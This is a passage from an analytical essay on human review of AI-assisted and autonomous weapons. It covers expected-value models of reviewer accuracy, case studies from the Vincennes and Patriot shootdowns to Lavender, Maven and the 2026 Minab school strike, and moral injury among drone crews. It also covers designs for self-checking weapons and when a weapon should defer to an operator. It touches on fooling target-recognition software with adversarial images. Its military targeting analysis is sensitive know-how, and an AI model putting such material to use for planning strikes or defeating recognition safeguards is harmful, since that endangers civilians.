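so it improves only if w/r is greater than a/(1 − a). When 72 per cent of first answers are right, as in Holbrook's laboratory, the reviewer has to overturn wrong answers at more than 2.6 times the rate of right ones. When 95 per cent are right, she has to do so at more than 19 times the rate, and at 99 per cent she needs a factor of 99.

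These thresholds apply when all mistakes are equally bad. If hitting the wrong target is ten times as bad as losing the right one, as in the earlier worked example, the thresholds fall to a tenth. The reviewer in that example had a factor of eight, which met the threshold of 1.9 when 5 per cent of the targets were wrong, but not the threshold of 9.9 when 1 per cent were.

Laboratory research shows that people can change their minds for the better, even very quickly. In *Changes of Mind in Decision-Making* (2009), Arbora Resulaj and colleagues had people watch a cloud of moving dots and reach left or right to indicate which way most of them were drifting. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved, but people sometimes changed direction mid-reach, and these changes corrected mistakes more often than they introduced them. The researchers proposed that the brain takes a moment to process what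 the eyes see, so the last fraction of a second of evidence arrived too late for the first choice but in time for a correction.

Slower second thoughts can also help. Justin Kruger and colleagues (2005) examined the erasures on 1,561 students' exam papers. Of the changes, 51 per cent went from a wrong answer to a right one, 25 per cent went from right to wrong, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. Most students still believed they should stick with their first instinct. These figures probably overstate the benefit of reconsidering, because students choose which answers to revisit and tend to pick the ones they doubt.

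In both studies people changed their minds because of further evidence or thought, whereas Holbrook's participants changed theirs because a robot disagreed. An operator who sees a clearer picture of the vehicle under the trees is like the people watching the dots. If all she gets is a software label or a superior's insistence, she is more like Holbrook's participants, and more time may not help her much.

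### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air passenger jet took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But a crew member had linked it to a military code, and others told the captain that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. One officer warned that it might be a commercial flight. The inquiry concluded that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had unconsciously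 distorted the data to fit that expectation.

Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of people overruling a machine that was right. The data Aegis recorded were correct, but it left the crew to identify the aircraft. The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate nearby, had followed the same aircraft and concluded that it was not a threat. So a human reviewer could have got it right, but the person who had to decide was in the middle of a battle and surrounded by people who had already made the same mistake.

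Fifteen years later, people failed in the opposite way. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks incoming missiles and aircraft and can fire at them automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in units that habitually relied on the automatic settings.

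On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after mistaking it for a missile designed to attack radars. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The aircraft's identification signal was not working, and the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace because their communications equipment had not arrived. On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), its crew did not intend to fire. They obeyed an order to ready their launchers, and the system, which was in automatic mode, launched by itself.

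A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have refused to fire, but they had been trained this way and had almost nothing to check the software against.

### Machine-generated targets in Gaza and Iran

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported on Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. Six unnamed intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew from a sample that about one in ten was a mistake. One officer said he spent around 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

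The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* says that, as a basic principle of the Israeli military, only a commander can make the final decision to use force. Kahn and colleagues, citing an investigation by *The Washington Post*, think the early reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong. They believe the strikes instead reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

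Outsiders cannot settle this because the military has not published records of the reviews. But if commanders had accepted a certain error rate, an officer who spent longer on a name might still have had no authority to reject it as uncertain. Some of the officers told *+972* that they treated the system's output much like an order.

The Iran war of 2026 has involved AI-assisted targeting on a larger scale. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within about a month. They were helped by the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps to identify targets. Many teams can review targets in parallel, and planners probably chose some targets long before, so the first day's rate of about one target every 86 seconds doesn't show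 how long each review took. But Kahn and colleagues note that an American corps using Maven, with 20 people, had earlier matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If the software replaces most of the staff, far fewer people are left to notice a mistake.

On the first day of the war, 28 February, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that outdated satellite images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed, according to Erfan's *Pentagon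 Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by then, and AI's role remained unresolved.

If Petraeus is right, a person approved the Minab strike, as many critics of autonomous weapons ask. That approval could do little good if the person looked at the same outdated images as the software. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that the American command responsible for the region has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

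| Attack | Time to review | Independent information | Authority to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Available on the ship, but misread | Yes |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | Very little | Yes |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | None after the launchers were ready | Little | Not in practice |
| Lavender targets, Gaza | About 20 seconds by one officer's account | Disputed | Formally yes; disputed in practice |
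| Minab, 2026 | Not public | Apparently out of date | Not public |

### The clumsy operator

MacIntosh worries that a clumsy operator could spoil a weapon's precision, a concern he credits to the roboticist Ronald Arkin. One of MacIntosh's examples is the automatic system that protects an aircraft carrier. It shoots at anything on the radar, giving priority to large, fast, close objects that do not answer a query with a civilian code. MacIntosh reasons that nothing needs to be above a carrier, so anything there is an enemy.

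The Vincennes case partly supports this argument. A machine that checked for a civilian code and a steady climb might have spared the airliner that a frightened crew shot down. But the Tornado's identification signal had failed, so a machine following a similar rule would have fired at it, much as the Patriot crew did. A person who knew where British aircraft were flying that night could have prevented the deaths. MacIntosh's rule works only if friendly and civilian aircraft always identify themselves or stay away.

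His other example, the weapon with metal detectors, relies on a similar assumption. In the Australian experiment, the briefing warned participants that civilians in the area carried weapons, as they do in many real wars. Even if a detector found every rifle, it could not distinguish fighters from armed civilians.

Arkin's general argument is that machines do not feel fear, fatigue or anger. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* summarises one consequence, which is that a robot with no need to protect itself can hold fire when in doubt, where a soldier might have to shoot in self-defence. This is a strong argument for replacing a frightened soldier at a checkpoint. It is a weaker argument for replacing a reviewer at a drone base, who is in no danger and can also wait, though she may still be tired or angry.

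Schwarz and Renic, in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), accept that the people who fight wars are flawed and that having a human on the loop is no panacea, but they consider a side-by-side comparison of humans and machines unproductive. They were answering a defence of autonomous weapons by the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller complains that his critics do not make clear whether they object to comparing the two at all or just expect machines to do worse.

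An army choosing who checks its strikes has to compare people with machines, but it could also combine the two, slow the attack down or not attack. The Patriot crew did badly with one minute to decide and no outside information. For an army deciding what to fix, it matters more whether they would also have done badly with a working data link.

The best reply to MacIntosh and Arkin is therefore that these disasters show what happens when people review decisions in terrible conditions. This reply is convincing for Minab, where the target was a fixed building and someone could have obtained a newer image of it. It is weaker for the Vincennes, because nobody could have given the captain another ten minutes if the aircraft really had been attacking. People also make mistakes when they have plenty of time, as in Kabul, where the team watched the white Corolla for eight hours and still misunderstood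 what they saw.

### When human review helps

The evidence suggests that people review a machine's advice better when they know the subject and can check the advice for themselves. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors in a simulated ward decided on drug doses, saw an AI's recommendation and then decided again. They rejected 92 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. They could examine the patient's chart and monitor, and they knew which doses were dangerous. However, the researchers had made some of the advice conspicuously dangerous, such as a large increase in a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure was already high. It is harder to spot a targeting error when a school looks like a barracks in an old photograph.

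Reviewers also benefit from knowing how reliable their source is, as the West Point cadets did. In *Black Box Warfare*, extra detail made people as willing to accept targets from the software as from human analysts, but greater acceptance helps only when the targets are good.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a machine's advice, or giving them the advice only if they ask for it. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overreliance on AI in planning healthy meals. But committing to an answer first is unlikely to be enough, since participants in their own study did that and still deferred to the robot. A reviewer probably also needs a reason for her answer that she can recheck.

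More accurate machines may make errors harder for reviewers to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people missed more errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved 99 good targets in a row may hardly look at the hundredth. When errors are rare, a reviewer would have to meet a higher standard to be useful, and she would be less likely to meet it.

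Very little of this evidence comes from real combat. One exception is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which analysed early American use of military AI in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after the technology was introduced, and found no evidence that the technology reduced it. This kind of analysis cannot show whether the people reviewing the targets caught any mistakes, or whether harm rose for other reasons.

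To find out how well its reviewers reconsider attacks under pressure, an armed force would have to record every attack they approved or cancelled and later check who or what had been there. No armed force is known to have published such figures. In the meantime, it could measure its reviewers' attention by inserting false targets into their work, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to luggage X-rays. It would need safeguards to keep anyone from acting on the false targets, but it would then know how many its reviewers catch when they are busy.

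## What is gained and lost when a person has the last word?

Reviewing strikes can harm the reviewer psychologically even if all her decisions are correct. MacIntosh thinks this harm is sometimes reason enough to leave the killing to a machine. His opponents reply that the distress is part of what keeps people from killing too readily, so an army that spared its own people this distress might kill more people.

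### Sparing the person who would have to kill

MacIntosh imagines a case in which some people must be killed to save many others, and nobody doubts that killing them is right. The person who killed them might develop crippling post-traumatic stress disorder and become suicidal, or the experience might coarsen her and make her more likely to do evil later. An autonomous weapon could kill the same people without either effect. She could still decide that someone has to die and leave only the killing to the machine, or she could leave the decision to it too.

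The harm he has in mind includes PTSD and moral injury. PTSD can follow exposure to death or serious injury. Sufferers relive the event, avoid reminders of it and stay constantly on edge. Moral injury comes from believing that one did something wrong, failed to prevent it, or belongs to a group that did it. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* lists guilt, shame, withdrawal from other people and loss of meaning among its symptoms, and notes that it can follow even conduct within the rules of engagement. According to the NATO Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence's *Drones and the psyche*, PTSD is mainly a response to fear, while moral injury involves guilt and shame.

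PTSD and moral injury often occur together. Among Ukrainians living through the war, the severity of one correlated with the severity of the other at between 0.47 and 0.58, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026).

Most people who face a morally troubling event do not develop a moral injury. In *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, 504 Swedish veterans reported such an event on deployment, and only eight scored above the cutoff for moral injury. But the condition is serious for those who have it. *Moral injury is independently associated with suicidal ideation and suicide attempt* surveyed 1,232 American veterans, health workers and first responders, 6 per cent of whom probably had a moral injury. Their odds of ever having attempted suicide were about six times as high as the other respondents', after adjusting for other mental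 health problems. The survey doesn't show whether the moral injury or the suicide attempt came first.

### What the studies of drone crews measured

MacIntosh gives no figures for how often killing harms the killer. Drone crews are the closest existing group to the people who would review an autonomous weapon's attacks, since they too watch their targets on a screen from a safe place.

*Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) surveyed US Air Force crews anonymously. A 2019 Air Force survey, *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria*, covered only crew who had seen at least one traumatic event in real time. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) used medical records from 2012 to 2014 to compare drone operators with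 other enlisted soldiers. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) surveyed Israeli operators by questionnaire.

| Study | People | Result | What went with worse symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chappelle and colleagues | 1,094 US Air Force crew | 10.72% in high distress; 1.57% with severe PTSD symptoms | Weeks of more than 50 hours; for distress, also night or swing shifts and over two years in the job |
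| *Combat and operational risk factors* | 715 US Air Force crew | 6.15% met the symptom criteria for PTSD | Long weeks; seeing the enemy kill bystanders; feeling partly responsible for harm to bystanders |
| Nelson and colleagues | 2,856 US Army operators among 678,548 soldiers | PTSD diagnosis in 3.26% of operators and 6.87% of others | Being an operator went with a 34% lower risk after adjustment |
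| Gal and colleagues | 41 Israeli operators | No sign of clinical PTSD | More than three years in the job |

None of these studies measured moral injury. In the survey by Chappelle and colleagues, crews blamed their stress on staff shortages, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours, and nobody listed combat as a top source of it. That evidence suggests an air force could help its crews more by hiring more people than by letting a machine fire the missiles. The Army figures are reassuring about the job as a whole, but they are weak evidence about the effects of killing, since many of the Army's operators flew surveillance missions and may never have killed anyone.

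The 2019 survey comes closest to measuring guilt, because it included a question about feeling responsible for the death or injury of bystanders. But crew who had watched enemy forces kill bystanders were also at higher risk, even though they had made no decision that caused those deaths, so a weapon that took over the firing would not protect a person who still had to watch.

For *Distance in War*, Campo (2015), an Air Force officer, interviewed more than 100 Predator and Reaper crew members who had killed, and asked them directly about killing. Nearly three quarters reported an emotional response to their first kill, and about a third reported negative emotions. Among former fighter and bomber pilots, 10 per cent reported negative emotions, compared with 44 per cent of pilots who had flown transport or reconnaissance aircraft. Four days after a strike, one crew member began to think about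 a child growing up without the father he had killed. Within about two weeks he broke down and sought help, wanting to know "if God was OK" with his work. That sounds like moral injury, but most of the responses Campo recorded were milder. One man, for example, said he did not feel guilty but would rather not kill again.

Better figures may come soon. DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025) reports that Congress wanted the Pentagon to measure moral injury, PTSD and burnout among drone crews and their supporting analysts, and to compare the results with those for other aircrew and ground combat troops. According to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, the requirement became part of the defence act for 2026 and gives the Pentagon a year, so the results are due around the end of 2026. A drone specialist told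 DefenseScoop that the study would probably not cover short-range drone fighting of the kind seen in Ukraine. Veteran Hub (2026) calls the experience of operators there under-researched.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (2026) has presented a model of how watching combat contributes to moral injury in drone crews and how social support protects against it. Campbell (2026) reports in *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield* that US Army chaplains are preparing for more such injuries as AI reaches the battlefield. But nobody seems to have measured how often people who approve a machine's targets suffer moral injury.

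### The firing squad and the grenade

In a firing squad, several people shoot at once so that none of them has to know who killed the prisoner. MacIntosh applies this to operators who each launch an autonomous drone at the same target. If they can track and recall their drones, they can work out whose will probably be the fatal one. That operator recalls hers, another drone becomes the one likely to kill the target, and its operator does the same. The attack may then fail. Otherwise, the last operator realises too late that hers will be the fatal drone, or someone knowingly lets theirs continue, and one person faces the guilt alone. MacIntosh concludes that it may be better if the operators cannot find out whose drone is the fatal one.

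The attack fails only if every operator recalls her drone. If each of n operators would do so with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of failure is rⁿ. With five operators, that is about 3 per cent when r = 0.5 and 59 per cent when r = 0.9. So the attack will probably fail only when almost every operator is unwilling to kill, and a commander who learned that about her operators ought to ask why. They may object only to doing it themselves, as Robert Graves did when he handed his rifle to the sergeant, or they may think the target should live.

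The army could also give the group a single abort command that recalls every drone, without showing whose drone is in front. An operator who saw a child could then stop the attack, and if it went ahead, nobody would know who had killed the target. This would preserve most of what MacIntosh wants and keep the last chance to correct a mistake. The operators would be just as responsible, since each of them meant to kill when they launched a drone.

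In MacIntosh's other example, someone has to stop a room of people to save a larger number. She could throw in a grenade, which would kill some, maim others and injure the rest slightly. Or, if she could move at superhuman speed, she could push a piece of shrapnel into each person by hand, choosing who gets the large pieces and who gets the small ones. The injuries would be the same, but MacIntosh thinks the second method is morally worse. Where the targets are spread over a large area, an autonomous weapon that attacks whomever it comes across could take the place of the grenade. The person in charge would then make only one morally questionable decision, to use the weapon.

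Many people will share his reaction to the sack of shrapnel. One explanation is that, when everyone has an equal claim to be spared, a lottery is fairer than one person's choice. But an autonomous weapon is a poor lottery, because it attacks the people its sensors pick out most easily, perhaps those in the open or those too badly hurt to hide. The person with the sack could also make the choice fairer by drawing lots.

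The example also depends on MacIntosh's assumption that everyone in the room is equally liable to be killed. He accepts that careful individual choices are better when liability differs. In practice, one of the people may be wounded or trying to surrender, and an attacker usually has to look at them one by one to find out. If she doesn't look because she wants to avoid the agony of choosing, she won't learn which of them she has no right to kill.

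### Hesitation as a safeguard

Almeida, Mendonça and Filgueiras (2025), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the 'Right for Machine Hesitation'*, hold that moral decisions depend on the human capacity to hesitate. They accept that a machine can run repeated checks, but deny that it can pause for ethical reflection. A munition programmed to wait ten seconds would therefore not be hesitating in their sense, because it would not be considering whether the killing is right.

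Campo's interviews contain the best evidence that hesitation saves lives. Twenty-two of the just over 100 crew members interviewed described being told to strike a target when something "did not feel right" about the situation, the identification or the surroundings. Each found out more and then recommended or demanded something other than an immediate strike. All 22 believed that obeying without delay would almost certainly have caused collateral damage or killed civilians. These are their own accounts, and Campo does not report how often a crew's hesitation let a dangerous person escape.

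In these cases, doubt before the strike helped. An army would ideally keep that doubt and spare people the guilt afterwards. It probably can't separate the two completely, because a person who takes a death seriously enough to question it beforehand is also likely to be troubled by it later. But the 22 stories don't show that anyone has to suffer lasting harm for the safeguard to work.

Reluctance doesn't always protect the target either. About 4 per cent of Campo's interviewees disliked killing so much that they took steps to avoid it. Half of them told their superiors, who moved them away from missions likely to involve a strike, and the rest avoided such missions secretly. This spared their consciences, but another crew could fly the mission, and the killing was left to people who minded it less.

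Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, are more concerned with whole institutions. They argue that some of the worst killing in history was cold and systematic, in reply to defenders of autonomous weapons who point out that rage and fear drive soldiers to atrocities. They use the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how ordinary people came to take part. Authorization makes people readier to accept violence because someone in authority has approved it. Routinization divides the killing into small tasks, so people concentrate on doing each one well and have fewer occasions to ask whether it is right. Dehumanization strips the victims of their human status, and the killers also lose part of theirs because they stop acting on their own judgment.

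They argue that autonomous weapons strengthen all three, because operators defer to software they do not understand, each person handles one piece of the process, and the weapon treats people as patterns in data. They do not equate this with genocide. One of their closer comparisons is the Vietnam War, in which American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Soldiers came to treat almost anyone in Vietnamese peasant clothing as a possible enemy, and a medic who served there called the system "a real incentivizing of death".

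People did the killing in Vietnam and in all of Renic and Schwarz's other historical cases, which is a problem for their argument. If a human conscience at the point of killing were a strong safeguard, it should have worked in those cases. Renic and Schwarz answer that a person can at least recognise when to relent, whereas an autonomous weapon has no such capacity. That is a reason to expect that removing people would reduce restraint somewhat, though their historical cases cannot show by how much.

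Their discussion of American drone strikes suggests that conscience often fails as a safeguard because distress restrains killing only when it falls on someone with the power to stop. As the strikes became routine, the standards for choosing targets slipped. Barack Obama later said that the programme gave people "the illusion that it is not war" and that he had had to impose reforms. Yet Renic and Schwarz note that the dehumanization was mainly at the level of policy, and that many accounts from the crews describe intimacy and strain. *The Distance Paradox*, a study of Reaper crews, describes the "re-humanising" of targets whom crews watch closely. The people who felt the burden most therefore had little say over how many strikes there were, while those who did have a say were further from the deaths.

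Handing the attack to a machine would spare a drone crew real harm, but it would also remove the chance that someone like Campo's 22 would object. That would be a bad trade wherever the target's identity is in doubt. In MacIntosh's case, nobody doubts that the killing is right, so there is no mistake for an objection to prevent, but a commander can seldom know that she is in such a case.

### A role without a choice

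MacIntosh points out that some people in the loop already follow such strict procedures that they have no real power to decide. A machine could do their job, yet they carry the guilt of having taken part in a death. He asks why the army should not spare them that guilt.

Renic and Schwarz, who oppose MacIntosh, describe the same problem. They compare an operator who has seconds to act on a machine's output to one more program in the network. They also recall Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had a fairly minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima and suffered immense guilt over it. But they want people who use violence to understand what they are doing and be able to stop, so they would give the operator more power, while MacIntosh would remove her from the decision.

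Having no choice does not seem to protect people from moral injury. The standard military definition, which *Compromised Conscience* quotes, includes "failing to prevent" a wrong and witnessing one. Several of the Swedish veterans described orders that kept them from helping. Their ambulances could not enter a bombed city, or their commanders would not let them help a police post under attack. An operator who sees a family beside the target and has no authority to abort would be in much the same position.

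If a reviewer's approval can't change anything, MacIntosh is right that she bears the guilt for no benefit to the target. An army should either remove her or give her the time, information and authority to refuse. Giving her that power is better where reviewers catch enough mistakes to justify the valid strikes they wrongly abort. Keeping her only so that the army can say a human approved the strike harms her and protects nobody else, unless she is willing to report what she saw.

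### Commanders who delegate

MacIntosh points out that commanders pass on decisions to kill all the time, in reply to those who think it wrong to ease one's conscience this way. A commander sets the aim of an operation and leaves her subordinates to decide whom to kill, when and how. MacIntosh defends this partly as a military necessity, because the people closest to the fighting have to settle the details. It also spreads the moral burden. Commanders make deadly decisions again and again, and he thinks they can escape moral fatigue only if they don't also have to choose each victim. He thinks delegating to a machine would be better still, because a machine has no conscience to harm.

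But a lieutenant who receives such an order still has to look at the people she may kill. She can refuse, ask for new instructions or report that the order was a mistake, and the commander relies on her to do so. This eases the commander's conscience by shifting some of the burden to the lieutenant. If the subordinate is a machine, nobody takes on that burden. MacIntosh regards this as an advantage, but it leaves the commander as the only person in the chain who could have qualms about the killing, and he wants to spare the commander the details that might prompt them.

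MacIntosh would still blame a commander who deliberately gives authority to someone she knows is likely to commit an atrocity, or to a machine whose design makes it highly unpredictable. On this view, she may accept a small risk of disaster if the expected moral gain is large enough. But to judge that risk, she has to know what the weapon has done on earlier missions and to whom, and she can't know that if she has been spared the details.

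## Can a weapon check and stop itself, and when should it hand over?

An army that lets a machine kill could also let it check whether the decision to kill is still right. MacIntosh thinks that if a decision needs reconsidering until the last moment, getting the final judgment right matters more than whether a human or a machine makes it. Because machines are fast and never tire, he would often prefer a robot that can detect changes in the moral situation and adjust its behaviour.

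### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known design for a weapon that checks itself is the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed with US Army funding in the late 2000s. It is named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. One part of the robot's software proposes an attack, and the governor checks the proposal against coded rules before the weapon can fire.

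The governor first turns the sensor data and mission orders into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". It then checks the attack against a list of prohibitions, some from the laws of war and some from the mission's orders, and blocks the attack if it would break any of them. Otherwise, the governor checks whether the orders require the attack, and blocks it if they don't. Finally, it searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to anyone else. If even that would do too much harm for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack. The governor repeats this process each time the software proposes an attack, and reports any rule that the attack would have broken.

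Arkin's group tested a prototype on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside the permitted zone, and the governor blocked the attack because the rules protected the cemetery as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy was surrounded by a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a place to drop a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings, although it might kill the people in the taxi.

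The group had invented the figures for blast damage and for how much harm each target justified, so the demonstration showed only that the software could follow its rules. The demonstration also assumed that the drone had identified everything correctly. If the software over the farmland has mistaken a farmer's truck for a rocket launcher, the attack can pass every test. In Kabul, the strike team believed that there were two men in the courtyard and no civilians. A governor that relied on that belief would probably have allowed the missile.

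Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use the design. He said researchers hand in a project and get "little or no feedback".

### A weapon that can only refuse

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, proposed a simpler design, the "minimally-just" weapon. People would choose the target, and the weapon would abort its attack if it detected something on a short list of protected things, such as a red cross, a hospital or a person surrendering. Unlike Arkin's governor, it would not weigh military value against civilian harm. Galliott and Scholz think such complex reasoning gives a machine more chances to make a fatal mistake. They describe the concept but do not report building such a weapon.

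The earlier worked example shows why such a modest check could be useful. There, 5 per cent of targets were wrong, a wrong hit did 100 units of harm and a right hit was worth 10. Suppose the weapon recognises only a tenth of the wrong targets, because most farmers' trucks carry no emblem, but it also refuses only 1 per cent of the right ones. Its refusals change the value of each strike by

0.05 × 0.1 × 100 − 0.95 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.5 − 0.095 = +0.405

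So a check that misses nine mistakes in ten can still be worth having if it rarely stops a good strike. But if the enemy painted red crosses on a tenth of its launchers, the weapon would refuse about 11 per cent of the right targets, and using the check would result in a loss of about 0.54 per strike.

Galliott and Scholz reply that misusing the emblem is a war crime, and that an army could compare the emblems it sees with the Red Cross's records. They also want the weapon to respond only to protected objects that the people who chose the target did not expect. This would let an army attack launchers that it knew were carrying false emblems. But the design guards against ignorance much better than against bad intentions, because the weapon would not stop a commander who knowingly attacked a real hospital.

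An enemy could also attack the recognition software. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which researchers put stickers on stop signs, and an image classifier took every one for a speed limit sign. A second team found that software which first locates the sign in the whole scene was not fooled, and Galliott and Scholz doubted that any one trick would work at every distance and angle. But in 2018 Shang-Tse Chen and colleagues printed stop signs that fooled this kind of software too. Someone could use similar methods to hide a real red cross from a weapon, or to add one that only the weapon would detect. Even without interference, a cross painted on a roof may not show up on radar or a thermal camera.

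The weapon could also carry a list of protected places. Such a list might have stopped the missile that hit the school in Minab, but only if it included the school and somebody had kept it up to date without relying on the old images that the planners used.

### What weapons in service check

In Ukraine, jamming has led armed forces to give weapons more control over the final approach. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a drone pilot said his 20-kilometre strike on an apparent Russian tank would have been impossible without AI guidance. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), Ukraine's long-range drones switch from manual to autonomous control near the target, and their software then analyses live video to identify military equipment and adjust the strike.

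Tracking software gives a weapon a second look at its target, but mainly to help the weapon hit. The software works out where a vehicle is, and somebody has usually decided to attack that vehicle before the software locks on. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI in Ukrainian systems handles particular functions, such as recognition and navigation, but typically not the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking a target.

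A Swedish drone chose a target and struck it, but relied on a map that people had drawn, according to Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. A boundary on a map is one of the easiest limits for a weapon to check, as long as it knows its own position.

Late changes of course can also be mistakes. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, then veered away at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. If there had been a house nearby, the same fault could have killed the people inside.

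Most of the available figures measure accuracy. In Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*, the president of Shield AI, an American company, said that munitions using its software hit their targets at least 75 per cent of the time in real conflicts. That figure comes from the seller, and it does not show how many of the targets were the right ones. Public evidence of a weapon in service calling off its own attack to spare a civilian is hard to find.

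### Making the same mistake twice

A weapon that checks its own target may repeat its first mistake. If a tarpaulin over some pipes made a truck look like a rocket launcher, the same software using the same camera will probably misidentify it again. A second check that catches 80 per cent of wrong targets in a general test might still catch very few of those the first check missed.

Suppose it catches only 10 per cent of the first check's mistakes and falsely aborts 10 per cent of the good strikes. It then changes the value of the attack by

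0.05 × 0.1 × 100 − 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45

This check rejects right and wrong targets equally often, so it is no better than cancelling one attack in ten at random. A reviewer with the same rate of false aborts who caught 80 per cent of the mistakes would add 3.05.

Repeated looks can also make the software overestimate the probability that its target is right. Suppose its camera confirms a real launcher 90 per cent of the time and a wrong target 30 per cent of the time. A confirmation is three times as likely if the target is right, so it triples the odds from 19 to 1 to 57 to 1, a probability of about 98.3 per cent. If the software treats five confirmations in a row as independent, it triples the odds five times and reaches 99.98 per cent. But if the same tarpaulin caused all five, the last four added no information, and the estimate should still be 98.3 per cent.

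A second check is more useful if it uses different evidence. A thermal camera might show that the "rocket tubes" are cold plastic, and a view from the other side might show the driver's children. Even the same camera gets a better picture as the munition approaches, since halving the distance doubles the number of pixels across the vehicle. But the best picture arrives just before the last recall point. Using a different program with the same camera helps less, especially if engineers trained both programs on the same images.

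### When to ask a person

A weapon could attack when it is confident that the target is right, abort when it is confident that the target is wrong, and refer the cases in between to a person. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out a rule of this kind in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. In the rule's simplest form, the machine leaves a character unclassified if its best guess is too likely to be wrong, given how bad an error would be compared with giving no answer.

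For the munition, let p be the probability that it has found the right target. With the earlier values, attacking is worth 10p − 100(1 − p) and aborting is worth nothing. If the operator catches 80 per cent of wrong targets and falsely aborts 10 per cent of right ones, referring the decision to her is worth

0.9 × 10p − 0.2 × 100(1 − p) = 29p − 20

The munition should choose the option with the highest value. The table shows how the best choice depends on the operator and on how much harm a wrong hit would do.

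| Situation | Abort if p is below | Refer if p is between | Attack if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operator available | 90.9% | Never | 90.9% |
| The operator above, answering at once | 69.0% | 69.0% and 98.8% | 98.8% |
| The same, but 20% of targets escape while she decides | 69.0% | 69.0% and 96.8% | 96.8% |
| An operator who rejects 10% of right and wrong targets alike | 90.9% | Never | 90.9% |
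| The operator above, if a wrong hit does 1,000 units of harm | 95.7% | 95.7% and 99.9% | 99.9% |

If the operator is good, a munition that is 95 per cent confident should refer the decision to her. The table favours operators, though, because it assumes they do equally well on every image, and an image that is unclear to the software may also be unclear to a person.

In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed "learning to defer", in which a machine learns from past cases when the person who would take over is likely to do better. A machine should not refer a case merely because its confidence is low. If thick smoke hides the vehicle from everyone, referring the decision to the operator gains little. But a Patriot battery should have referred the decision about the Tornado even if its software rated its identification as highly certain, provided it could reach someone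 who knew where British aircraft were flying.

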